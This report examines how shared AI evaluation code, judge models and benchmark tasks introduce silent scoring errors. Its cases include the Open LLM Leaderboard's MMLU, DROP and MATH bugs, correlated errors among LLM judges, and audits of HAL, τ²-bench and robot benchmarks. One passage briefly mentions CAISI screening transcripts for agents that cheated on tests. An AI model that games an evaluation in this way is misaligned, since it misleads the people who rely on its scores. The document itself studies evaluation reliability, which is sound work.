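These organisations share a framework, but not necessarily tests. Apollo, for example, writes its own evaluations, so a wrong answer key in Inspect Evals wouldn't affect it, though a bug in Inspect itself might. Governments do share some tests. Michael Schmatz of the UK institute wrote, in a statement supporting Arcadia Impact's funding appeal, that CAISI based its version of Cybench, a benchmark of hacking challenges, on the one in Inspect Evals. CAISI publishes Cybench scores when it compares Chinese and American models, including 73.5 for GPT-5 and 40.0 for the Chinese model Kimi K2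 Thinking. A bug in the Inspect Evals version could therefore affect both institutes' scores.

The code's maintainers are another bottleneck. Arcadia Impact's funding appeal lists the British and American institutes, METR and the research organisation RAND as users of Inspect Evals, but in September 2025 the maintainers expected to have the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff for the next three months. Donors then gave the $50,000 that the maintainers had requested to raise this to about three.

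All this evidence comes from organisations that chose to announce what they use, and most of them work on AI safety. Inspect has become the usual choice in that small group, but the evidence doesn't cover what the big AI companies run internally, which is probably where most evaluation takes place.

### Judges and hosting

There is much less evidence about judge models, and nobody seems to have counted how many published results depend on the same one or two judges. When CAISI looks for cases where agents cheated on a test, it avoids depending on a single judge by giving each transcript to three different reviewer models and combining their scores, though the three may share some mistakes.

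Hosting looks more concentrated, most obviously on Hugging Face. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) examined 24,065 dataset repositories there and found that downloads followed a power law, with a few datasets accounting for much of the traffic. Even the results database that Batzner and colleagues built to bring scattered evaluations together is on Hugging Face. Copies elsewhere would protect against an outage, but evaluations can also depend on the company's software. Arcadia Impact reports that some evaluations stopped working entirely when Hugging Face moved to version 4.0.0.

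## How does a bug in shared scoring code reach many results?

A bug in scoring code is often a silent error, which produces a plausible score and no error message. By contrast, when a Hugging Face update stopped some evaluations from running, users could see that something was wrong.

Averaging makes such a fault hard to see. Suppose a model answers 70% of a benchmark's 1,000 questions correctly, but the scorer rejects any answer with a percentage sign, and 3% of the model's correct answers contain one. The model's score falls to 67.9%. With 1,000 questions, chance gives the score a margin of error of about 2.8 points either way, so the drop looks like bad luck or a slightly weaker model. Using 100,000 questions would shrink the margin to 0.3 points, but the score would still be about 2.1 points too low.

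### Three faults on one leaderboard

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard used lm-eval to score and rank publicly downloadable language models, so a fault in lm-eval's scoring could affect every model in the table. Hugging Face published detailed accounts of three such problems.

In 2023, users noticed that the LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU on the Open LLM Leaderboard than in the paper that introduced them. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to differences in the evaluation code. LLaMA's developers had adapted the script released with MMLU, while the leaderboard ran lm-eval's own version. Hugging Face tested eight models with both versions and with HELM's, a comparison that Biderman and colleagues recount.

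All three sent nearly the same prompt but differed in what they counted as the model's answer. The original script compared the probabilities of the four letters and took the highest. HELM's code had the model write its answer, so the right letter had to be more probable than every other possible word. In Hugging Face's example, a model ranks the correct letter above the other three but would have written "Zygote", so it gets the point from the original script but not from HELM's code. The lm-eval version compared the probabilities of whole answers, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch", so a model that gave the right letter the highest probability could still lose the point because of the wording that followed.

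| MMLU score (%) | Original script | HELM | lm-eval, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Falcon-40B ranked third with the original script and HELM, but first with lm-eval. LLaMA-65B lost about 15 points under lm-eval, while GPT-NeoX-20B, which scored close to chance on the other two, gained 7. The original script and HELM differed by at most 2.4 points on each of the eight models, so the "Zygote" problem mattered much less than the choice between scoring letters and scoring whole answers.

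It is debatable whether this was a bug. Comparing whole answers is a reasonable way to run a multiple-choice test, but the resulting scores aren't comparable with the published ones. Contributors rewrote lm-eval's version to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models.

The episode also shows the harm of having no shared standard. Hugging Face imagines a researcher who trains a perfect copy of LLaMA-65B, gets 48.8 from lm-eval, sees about 64 in the paper and concludes that the training has failed. Differences in the scoring code both caused the discrepancy and exposed it. Hugging Face concluded that shared tools such as lm-eval and HELM are invaluable because nobody could compare results across papers without them. Even with these tools available, Stanford CRFM complained in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) that model developers were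 still reporting MMLU scores from non-standard prompting methods.

Later in 2023 the leaderboard added DROP, a benchmark in which models read a paragraph and then count, sort or calculate. Its main score is F1, which measures the word overlap between a reply and the reference answer. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, and their scores had little relation to their results on other tests. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* post on DROP describes two causes.

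One bug was in the code that puts numbers into a standard form, so that "10" and "10.0" count as the same answer. The code recognised a number only if an ordinary space followed it. In Hugging Face's example, the right answer was 10, and the model wrote "10" followed by two line breaks and "Passage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360". The code treated "10" and "Passage" as a single item and didn't convert it, but it did convert the reference answer to "10.0". A later step separated the model's "10" from "Passage", but "10" no longer matched "10.0".

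The other cause was the rule for ending a reply. The harness cut off each reply at the first full stop, which turned 12.25 into 12, and not one model got credit for a decimal answer. The rule also penalised good models that had picked up the format of the examples in the prompt. They gave the answer, started writing the next question and carried on until they reached a full stop. In the census example, the scorer ended up with seven distinct words. Even if "10" had matched, only one word in seven would have been right. F1 combines this precision of 1/7 with a recall of 1, since the reply does contain the whole reference answer:

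F1 = 2 × (1/7 × 1) / (1/7 + 1) = 0.25

A bare "10" would have scored 1.

Hugging Face doesn't give a corrected ranking, but it names Falcon-180B and Mistral-7B among the models that did worse than expected. As a quick test, it cut the saved replies at the first line break and scored them again, and the new scores agreed well with the models' scores on other benchmarks. Rescoring could not recover the missing parts of decimal answers, though. A proper repair meant rerunning more than half of the examples, and the last full update of the leaderboard had taken eight years of GPU time, so Hugging Face removed DROP instead.

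The investigation, done with help from EleutherAI's developers, showed that lm-eval followed the official DROP code very strictly. Copying the official code had just solved the MMLU problem, but with DROP it introduced the fault. Any other harness that copied the DROP code as closely would have had the same fault.

The third problem was in a set of 1,324 hard maths problems from the MATH benchmark. The prompt showed five worked examples, and models had to end their solutions as the examples did, with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The scorer extracted the text in the answer slot, converted it to a mathematical expression and compared it with the key. All three steps could fail, according to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025). The extraction step gave no credit to a model that concluded "he has 5 cars", with the 5 boxed as the final answer,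 because it hadn't used the required sentence. The conversion step could not handle many intervals and matrices, or "100%". The comparison step treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers.

Hugging Face fixed this by changing three lines of code to call a new parser, then re-evaluated all 3,751 models ever submitted. The average score rose by 4.66 points, or 61 problems. The scores of Qwen models more than doubled, and those of DeepSeek models almost tripled because they usually put their answers in boxes. Some models gained nearly 90 points on the algebra questions. The top 20 for maths changed almost completely. The top four in the overall ranking kept their places, but many models further down rose by 200 places or more. As in the earlier invented example, a scorer that accepted only one phrase had put models in the wrong order, this time in a ranking of thousands.

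Users read the score as a measure of mathematical ability, and for that purpose it was badly wrong, though some people might want to penalise a model that ignores the format of five examples. Hugging Face found the problem after noticing that Qwen models scored much lower than their developers had reported, and one user commented that he had raised this "a while ago". Hugging Face now urges everyone to adopt the new parser, which makes it a shared scorer too. One row of the post's table shows the parser extracting 4 from a boxed 41. This is probably a typo, but a real error like this would affect everyone who adopted the parser.

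In all three cases, people became suspicious because scores looked too low. They could compare the leaderboard with scores the models' developers had published for MMLU and MATH, and with other benchmarks for DROP. A bug that raised scores by a few points would probably have gone unnoticed for longer, since developers have little reason to question a flattering result. The known bugs are therefore unlikely to be a fair sample of all scoring bugs.

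Occasionally somebody finds a fault without first noticing an odd score. In *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, a leaderboard user, ekurtic, counted the answer options in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The leaderboard adjusted scores for guessing on the assumption that every question had ten options, but about 17% had between three and nine. Hugging Face's staff agreed. If the adjustment is meant to give a random guesser zero, the mistake would instead give that guesser between 0.2 and 4.4 points, depending on how many options the affected questions have. The fault was fairly harmless for comparisons because the same formula applied to every model and could not change their order on that benchmark.

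### Why so few users check

For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing. Several remembered cases where a bug or poor documentation in a shared tool had invalidated research results. One had used a popular evaluation script that assumed an undocumented input format, which led to "massively inflated evaluation numbers" on a well-cited dataset. Gururaja and colleagues don't identify the script or the dataset, so readers can't tell how many papers the problem affected.

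Another researcher said bugs in toolkits are hard to diagnose because people "trust that the library is correct most of the time". The same person had found "many, many, many" bugs in toolkits, including those of Hugging Face and PyTorch, the most popular software for building neural networks. Someone else said people rely on such tools anyway because the field moves too fast for anyone to engage properly with the code. A supervisor had stopped asking students to write methods from scratch because the methods had become too complicated.

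This trust is understandable because shared tools save so much work. One participant recalled spending about 90% of their time re-implementing other people's papers before such tools existed, and others said that new students now need a few weeks to get started instead of six months. Many also thought that shared tools had made research easier to reproduce. The participants' recollections suggest that code can have many users without having many careful readers, but the group was small and mostly Western, so its accounts can't show how common serious bugs are.

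A difference between two working tools can be as hard to notice as a bug. When *CiteBench* (2022) rebuilt earlier systems for a benchmark of scientific writing, it switched software packages for computing ROUGE, which measures the overlap between a generated text and a reference text. Scores rose by about three points. Only one of the packages reduced words to their stems by default, so that "walking" matches "walk". Someone comparing papers that used different packages could easily mistake those three points for progress.

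### What bug reports can and can't show

Zhao and colleagues made the broadest count of what goes wrong in evaluation harnesses, covering 57 of them. They collected GitHub issues, which include bug reports, feature requests and questions, and kept the 16,560 about running evaluations. People labelled a sample by cause, and a language model classified the rest, having agreed with the human labels 89% of the time.

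Errors in scoring or in other calculations made up 8.3% of the issues, or roughly 1,370. Missing features (24.3%), poor documentation (20.3%) and missing checks on inputs and outputs (17.2%) were all more common. Still, the individual cases that Zhao and colleagues describe suggest that scoring errors are more than a minor problem.

Hugging Face's Evaluate library had a bug in a function that scores image segmentation, the task of labelling which pixels belong to which object. The function was meant to compute intersection over union, which divides the correctly labelled pixels by all the pixels that either the model or the answer key assigns to the object. It left the model's false alarms out of the total, so it computed recall instead. Suppose 50 pixels show a road and a model labels those 50 and another 50 as road. The correct score is 50%, but the faulty function would give 100%. The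 function ran without errors, and the bug was found when a user compared its output with that of another implementation.

Other cases come from lm-eval. A bug gave one Llama model nearly perfect scores on every summarisation task in a benchmark of long documents, and a user noticed only after looking up published results. The code for BBQ, the test of social bias, contained a fixed list of positions for "unknown" answers, so it misclassified more than 8,000 answers when someone ran it on data with a different layout. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Llama-2-7B scored 61.5% or 7.0% depending on which of two supported programs ran the model.

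Issue counts probably understate errors like these. Users notice a missing feature or a crashed installation immediately. A silent error enters the count only if somebody doubts a plausible number, has something to compare it with, tracks down the cause and reports it. Each issue also counts once, so a bug that corrupted a thousand published scores counts as much as a confusing line in the installation guide. Zhao and colleagues caution that their figures measure how often people report problems, not how severe the problems are.

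Most harnesses do little to help users spot a suspicious score. Only 22.8% quantify the uncertainty around a result, and 8.8% can alert users when a score gets worse between runs. These features would help most with faults introduced by an update. They would not have caught the DROP problem, which was there from the start. Confidence intervals also measure chance variation, not systematic scoring errors.

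### When the scorer is a language model

Parsers work poorly on essays, explanations and conversations, so many benchmarks use a judge model instead. Zhao and colleagues found that 61.4% of the harnesses let users set one up. If many benchmarks use the same judge, its bias causes errors in all of them, and a small code change can't remove that bias.

Using a judge from a different company than the tested model works as a precaution only if models from different companies make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using the saved answers behind two leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. For 71 models on Stanford's HELM, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. For 349 models on Hugging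 Face's leaderboard, which mostly used questions with ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for the company.

Using random choice as the baseline inflates the figures for shared mistakes, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Errors in the answer key would also inflate them, since two models that both give the right answer to a wrongly marked question appear to share a mistake. But a judge that tends to choose the same wrong options as the models it grades will still mark them unfairly, whatever the reason for the overlap.

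Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers as the answer key for all the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this model, the judge, is right on 80 questions out of 100. Model A is right on 60 of those 80. It is wrong on all 20 questions that the judge gets wrong, and on 12 of them it picks the same wrong option as the judge. Those 12 are marked correct, so A scores 72. Model B is right on all 80 and on 10 of the other 20, but those 10 are marked wrong. On 6 of the last 10, B picks the same wrong option as the judge, so it scores 86. The true scores are 60 for A and 90 for B, so using the judge's answers as the key shrinks the gap from 30 points to 14.

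The real data had the same pattern. Judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own company, and underrated stronger ones. This is a serious problem for a benchmark that keeps an old judge so that scores stay comparable, because new models will tend to be better than the judge.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges in a more realistic way. They took 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that make sense without answer options and gave them to 39 models twice, once with the options and once without. Nine judge models then marked the free-text answers right or wrong from their own knowledge, with no answer key. The multiple-choice answers provided a measure of true accuracy and of how similar each model was to each judge:

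similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option, averaged over all questions. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach. For example, two unrelated models that are each right on 70% of four-option questions agree on the right answer 49% of the time and on a wrong one 3% of the time, or 52% in total. If two real models with that accuracy agree 76% of the time, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5.

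Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Some of this correlation is expected, because better models deserve higher marks and also tend to agree more with a good judge. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%.

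Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of models from different developers grow more alike as the models become more capable. They report a correlation between similarity and higher marks, and don't claim that similarity causes the higher marks. Their judges also had a harder job than many do in practice. Giving the judge a reference answer should avoid much of this bias, because the judge no longer needs to know the answer itself. A reference answer doesn't help when there is no single right answer, such as when a judge decides which of two essays is better.

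### Do several judges solve the problem?

Most of those models are now old, but more recent work supports the same conclusion. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompt styles each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. Ten such judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, by the formula for averages given earlier.

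The more accurate judges were less independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as would happen by chance. If three judges with 92% accuracy made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. The actual majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, so the two extra judges improved accuracy very little.

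Some of this overlap may come from wrong labels. A judge with 92% accuracy disagrees with the label on about 32 of the 400 pairs. If 3% of the labels were wrong, 12 of those 32 could be cases where all three judges were right and the label was wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed the correlation in their main panel, but the small models in that panel made far more mistakes of their own, so wrong labels mattered less.

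The errors of frontier and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, so adding the weaker small models made the panel more independent. But the small models made enough errors to outweigh this benefit. A panel of six frontier and five small models was right on 91.5% of the pairs, slightly less often than the three frontier judges.

On a leaderboard, the order of the models usually matters more than any single verdict, and some researchers have hoped that judges' individual mistakes would cancel out in a ranking. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* using a preregistered plan, though they later dropped one judge. Five judges reviewed 4,000 pairs of responses from nine AI systems. The pairs came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous replies.

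Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the nine systems almost as the human voters did, each reversing 2 of the 36 pairs. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each reversed 6. GPT-6 Luna reversed 15, which is close to what a random ranking would produce. A benchmark that used Luna as its judge would therefore publish a very different leaderboard, and everyone who reused the benchmark would reproduce that leaderboard.

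Checking one judge against another helped in some cases. Human votes showed a clear winner for 23 pairs of systems. Luna alone reached a clear conclusion on 14 and was right on 7. When Han and Kim accepted Luna's conclusions only if Haiku agreed, 7 out of 8 were right, but the other 15 pairs had no conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite were each right on 22 of the 23 and made the same mistake, so comparing them did not reveal it.

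All three cheaper judges disagreed with the human voter on 15.8% of the response pairs where each picked a winner, compared with 3.5% if their disagreements had been independent. Han and Kim don't treat this overlap as proof of shared bias, because each pair had only one vote and a careless voter makes every good judge look wrong at once. Voters also have biases, so agreeing with them doesn't show that a judge's verdicts are better.

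Judges that differ in design or model family may not be independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with specialised decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, and found that their errors were correlated. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of the main decision model. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), mixing judges from different families did not restore independence when they all received the same prompt. This suggests that a shared prompt template can cause common errors, much as a shared parser can.

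*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) points out that more data can't remove a judge's bias. It estimates how strongly GPT-4 favoured models from its own company on MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations. The estimate implies that such a model would win about 60% of its comparisons with an equally good rival instead of 50%. This number is shaky, because the paper gives no confidence interval for it, and the caption of the main chart says the correction raises the favoured models' scores, when removing favouritism should lower them. Whatever the exact size of the bias, more data would not remove it, just as 100,000 questions could not fix the faulty scorer in the percentage-sign example.

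A judge can also be consistent but unfair. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found that two in commercial use gave almost the same verdicts when asked again but clearly favoured responses based on their position in the prompt. The paper also warns that companies can change the models behind their online services without changing the version number, so the scorer for many benchmarks could change on the same day without any edit to the shared code.

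## Why are shared agent evaluations especially prone to silent errors?

On an ordinary benchmark, the scorer compares the model's reply with a key, using the same few lines of code for every model. An agent works over many steps, using tools and changing files or databases, and the harness has to check afterwards whether the agent left everything in the right state. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) describes four ways this makes errors easier to miss.

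In a test where an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer, the grader runs when the conversation ends. If the agent signs off in an unexpected way, the harness may never call the grader and will usually store the attempt as a failure. Each call to the model also passes through several layers of software, and more than one may log it, so the total cost depends on which layers the code adds up. The grader often works out the correct final database by running the reference solution in the same simulated airline that the agent used, and its actions can end up in the agent's records. Developers also keep changing the scoring code while old results stay on the leaderboard, so two scores in the same column may come from different versions of the grader.

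### A leaderboard built to prevent bugs

A team at Princeton University built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) partly to get rid of common implementation bugs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) describes a shared harness that can run many different agents on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The team tested nine models in 21,730 attempts, which cost about $40,000, and published the logs.

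Their paper describes how fragile such work is. If an agent exceeds a provider's limit on requests and doesn't try again, the harness marks the task as a wrong answer. Together AI, a company that hosts models, switched its DeepSeek R1 service to a newer version of the model without changing the service's name, so runs from before and after the switch aren't comparable. The official code for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, included a scaffold that shows the agent worked examples, some of which came from the test. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this scaffold when an automated search of the logs revealed the leak, and they withdrew the results.

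Other faults stay hidden until agents improve. CORE-Bench, one of HAL's benchmarks, tests whether an agent can rerun the code from a scientific paper and answer questions about the results. Its developers ran each task three times by hand and accepted answers within a range based on those runs. If all three runs gave the same number, the scorer could reject an answer over a tiny rounding difference. This hardly mattered when the best agents scored about 20%, because they failed most of the tasks anyway. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78%, and the researcher Nicholas Carlini noticed that the scorer had rejected some valid answers. The HAL team accepted the model's answers on eight tasks and removed a ninth that was no longer possible. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that these changes raised the score to 95%.

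The same model had scored only 42% with HAL's standard scaffold for CORE-Bench. The older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher with that scaffold than with the one Carlini used. Giving every model the same scaffold can hide much of what some of them can do, even though it looks fair.

### The attempts that nobody graded

Liu's November 2026 audit covers HAL and τ²-bench, the successor to TAU-bench. Liu recalculated results from the two projects' published files, without running any agents or calling any models.

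HAL tested nine models on TAU-bench's airline tasks with two scaffolds, the benchmark-specific Tool-Calling and HAL's own Generalist, which works across several benchmarks. On the 41 of 50 tasks that involve looking up or changing data in the airline's database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower overall and did worse with eight of the nine models. Readers could easily conclude that a general-purpose agent is much less accurate than a benchmark-specific one.

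The grader had scored 98% of Tool-Calling's attempts and only 51% of the Generalist's. TAU-bench grades a conversation when the agent uses a tool that ends it, such as a transfer to a human, or when the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The Generalist did its work, sent the customer a closing message and quit. The simulated customer usually didn't reply with the stop signal, and in those cases the grader never ran and the harness recorded a score of zero.

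Liu graded the missing attempts by replaying the agent's actions in the simulated airline and applying the benchmark's own rule. The Generalist's score rose from 30% to 43% while Tool-Calling's barely changed, which closed the gap between them. The size of the correction varied by model, as the results for five of them show.

| Accuracy on the 41 tasks (%) | Tool-Calling, all graded | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all graded |
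|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49 | 52 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22 | 20 | 32 |
| GPT-5 | 44 | 34 | 43 |
| o4-mini | 41 | 18 | 38 |
| o3 | 49 | 20 | 38 |

The Generalist still trails with seven of the nine models, by just under 4 points on average, but its leads of 10 and 11 points with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet make up for this. The lead changed only with Gemini. A score of 40% on a single run of 41 tasks has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so most of the remaining differences could be due to chance.

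Most of the Generalist's gain came from tasks that only require looking things up. TAU-bench passes an attempt at one of these tasks if the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that did nothing would also pass. Tool-Calling was already getting these points, so it is fair to give them to the Generalist too, but they are weak evidence of its ability.

On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist rose only from 28% to 33%. This smaller gain is better evidence of lost successes, because the agent had made the required change itself in all 23 of the newly passed attempts. Liu does not give this figure for Tool-Calling, so the overall tie could hide a real gap on these harder tasks. Liu also accepted the benchmark's answers as correct, although 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults, according to Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page. The correction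 makes the comparison fairer, but neither score reliably measures skill.

### Doubled costs and misattributed actions

HAL also reports how much each run cost, so readers can see whether a small gain in accuracy is worth the money. When one piece of software calls the model through another, both can log the same reply, and HAL's code counted both entries. The reported cost was exactly double the true cost in 70 of the 134 runs Liu checked, and correct in 46.

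Whether a run's cost was doubled depended on the scaffold and the company providing the model. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, all ten runs with one scaffold had the right cost, while most runs with the other two showed about twice the right amount. An agent that actually cost $60 could therefore look more expensive than one that cost $100. HAL listed one airline run at $149.98 when the true cost was $74.99, and the error wasn't apparent from the figure because either amount would be believable for fifty tasks.

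A different fault affected the trajectories. TAU-bench's simulated airline keeps a list of every action taken in it. The grader resets the database and carries out the reference solution using the same function as the agent, so its actions are added to the same list. HAL then saved the whole list as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of these records, the agent had used no tools, yet the record contains the complete solution.

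This didn't change any scores, but it would mislead researchers who count an agent's actions or train a model on the trajectories. Some of the grader's actions are in the middle of a record, so deleting them from the end isn't enough. Liu replayed the saved action lists for tasks with at least two relevant actions. The replay matched the recorded score 70% of the time with the grader's actions included and 92% of the time without them.

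### Three re-gradings, three results

τ²-bench lets users re-grade saved trajectories with newer scoring code, which is meant to keep old results comparable with new ones. Liu examined what happened to three groups of tasks.

For the banking tasks, the developers announced that a new release would change the scores and published results from before and after the change. The fixes turned some failures into passes, and Liu found no passes that became failures. Even so, 4 of the 136 pairs among the leaderboard's 17 entries changed order, and Gemini 3 Flash rose from ninth place to joint fifth.

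The developers were less clear about the airline tasks. They had changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks and listed the fixes, but did not warn that old and new scores were no longer comparable. When Liu re-graded 800 saved attempts, 77 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Models' scores shifted by between −7 and +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

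Re-grading the telecom tasks wrongly lowered four scores by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 99% to 17%. Some of the saved attempts used a solo mode, in which the agent works without a simulated customer. The re-grading command detected this mode by looking for one particular agent name, but four files had a slightly different name. For those files, it rebuilt the simulated environment without the customer's tools, so every replayed action that used them failed. The command printed a warning for each failure but raised no error and reported a score as usual.

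A similar file with the expected name kept its original score, which confirms the cause. Somebody who saw only the 17% might think the agent was bad at the job.

### The response and the proposed checks

Liu reported the HAL errors on 3 September 2026. On 7 October a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three and had noted on the leaderboard that some costs are too high, that the Generalist's airline scores are a lower bound and that the trajectories contain the grader's actions. The team responded quickly and openly but had not corrected the published costs or archives by 3 November. τ²-bench's maintainers had not replied by then, and a volunteer's fix for the telecom fault was still awaiting approval.

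The audit is the work of one author and covers only two leaderboards, so it can't show how common such errors are. Liu expects to find more elsewhere because other agent evaluations have the same kinds of parts. This is plausible, but Liu did not survey them. The first version of the audit overlooked 73 Generalist attempts in which the grader's actions were in the middle of the record, a mistake the later version corrects. Liu accepts that none of the errors changes the conclusion about which generation of models is stronger. They matter more to readers choosing between two scaffolds or comparing costs.

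Liu proposes a cheap check for each error.

| Error | Proposed check | What it would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Ungraded attempts | Report the share of attempts that reached the grader | "51% graded" beside the Generalist's score |
| Doubled costs | Count each reply once, and print the ratio between the logged total and this figure | A ratio of exactly 2 |
| Grader's actions in trajectories | Label every action with whoever carried it out | The reference solution under the grader's name |
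| Airline re-grading with new criteria | Give the version of the grader and tasks behind each score, and publish every changed verdict | 77 changes in 800 attempts |
| Telecom re-grading without the right tools | Stop if too many replayed tool calls give a different result | An error message instead of a score of 17% |

Liu designed these checks after finding the errors they would have caught, so it is less clear whether they would catch unknown ones. Still, reporting the share of attempts that were graded would fill an obvious gap. *Rollout Cards* reports an audit of 50 popular repositories for training and testing models, none of which showed how many runs had failed or been skipped next to the main score. Most dropped failed runs without any visible count. Changing only the rules for scoring the same saved outputs moved results by up to 20.9 points.

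### Robots that received the wrong instructions

The audit *Faster and Better?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, September 2026) found similar problems in robot-control benchmarks. Chen and colleagues studied models that control a simulated robot using camera images and a written instruction. Other researchers speed up such models by approximating some of their calculations. This shouldn't make a robot more skilful, so Chen and colleagues became suspicious when some of the faster versions scored higher than the original. They found 22 bugs across seven benchmarks.

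The largest correction was in LIBERO-PRO, which adds variations to the older LIBERO benchmark. The code took each instruction from an old file name instead of the updated task. In one case the robot received an instruction to turn on a stove, but the code then checked that the stove was off. With the correct instructions, the original model's success rate on one set of tasks rose from 0.4% to 53.2%, and it moved from joint last place to first.

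That reversal could easily be chance, because the new winner leads by at most a percentage point. The three faster versions rose from 0.4–0.6% to 52.2–52.8%. The bug had affected all four versions almost equally, so it barely distorted the comparison between them, but a reader would have concluded that none of the robots could do the tasks.

Other bugs affected some versions of the model more than others. One task asked the robot to place a shoe on a mat, but the checker also required the toe to point in a particular direction, which the instruction didn't mention. Once Chen and colleagues removed this requirement, the original model's success rate rose from 65% to 74%, while the fastest version's rose only from 68% to 69%. The fastest version had already been placing shoes in the direction shown in its training demonstrations.

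Some bugs raised scores. In RoboCasa, a benchmark of kitchen tasks, the code for one task could choose the same counter as both the starting point and the destination, so the task counted as complete before the robot moved. After the fix, the model's success rate fell from 20% to 0%. Another RoboCasa bug resembles the telecom fault in τ²-bench. When someone reloaded a saved scene, the checker could use target positions from a different scene and mark a success as a failure.

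The robotics benchmark LIBERO didn't specify which version of the MuJoCo physics simulator to install, and different versions produced different images for the robot. Using version 3.3.2 instead of the newer 3.8.1 raised success on one task from 62% to 88%. Two laboratories could therefore run the same benchmark code on the same model and get very different results.

Chen and colleagues probably overstate how often the repairs favour the original model. They started with tasks on which a faster version had beaten the original, and some of those wins must have been luck. When they ran such a task again, the luck would tend to disappear and the original would look better even if the repair had done nothing. This problem doesn't apply where they changed only the checker and scored the same recorded attempts twice, and luck couldn't explain a jump from 0.4% to 53.2%.

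### What open logs can and can't do

Liu could audit HAL only because its team had published so much. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* site offers logs of every model call, encrypted to keep the test material away from automated scrapers, and a script to decrypt them. In its *𝜏-Bench leaderboard* announcement, the company Sierra promises full trajectories and public code for each τ²-bench entry. If the two projects had published only scores, an outsider could not have found out which attempts the grader had skipped.

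But open code can also give false reassurance, because anyone who reruns it will reproduce its errors. Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard put a tick beside results that the HAL team had reproduced, including the run with the doubled cost of $149.98. Rerunning the same code could confirm that the result was repeatable, but not that the code had added up the costs correctly. Liu found the error by recalculating the total from the individual calls in a different way, then repeated the HAL calculations with separately written code.

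Corrections also spread less easily than the data. HAL's warnings are on its web pages, so researchers who downloaded the trajectories before October may never see them. Liu therefore suggests putting a machine-readable list of known errors inside the archive, with the affected records and instructions for correcting them. Software that loads the archive could then apply the corrections automatically, even if the original files never change.

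## What happens when shared tasks are wrong, leak, go out of date or disappear?

Even perfect scoring code gives misleading results if the tasks are faulty. Separately written harnesses offer little protection because they all load the same questions and answer key.

### Wrong answers in the key

MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, was heavily used for years before anybody checked it systematically. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts checked 100 questions from each subject and found faults in more than 9% of these 5,700 questions. Weighting by subject size gives an estimate of 6.49% for the whole benchmark.

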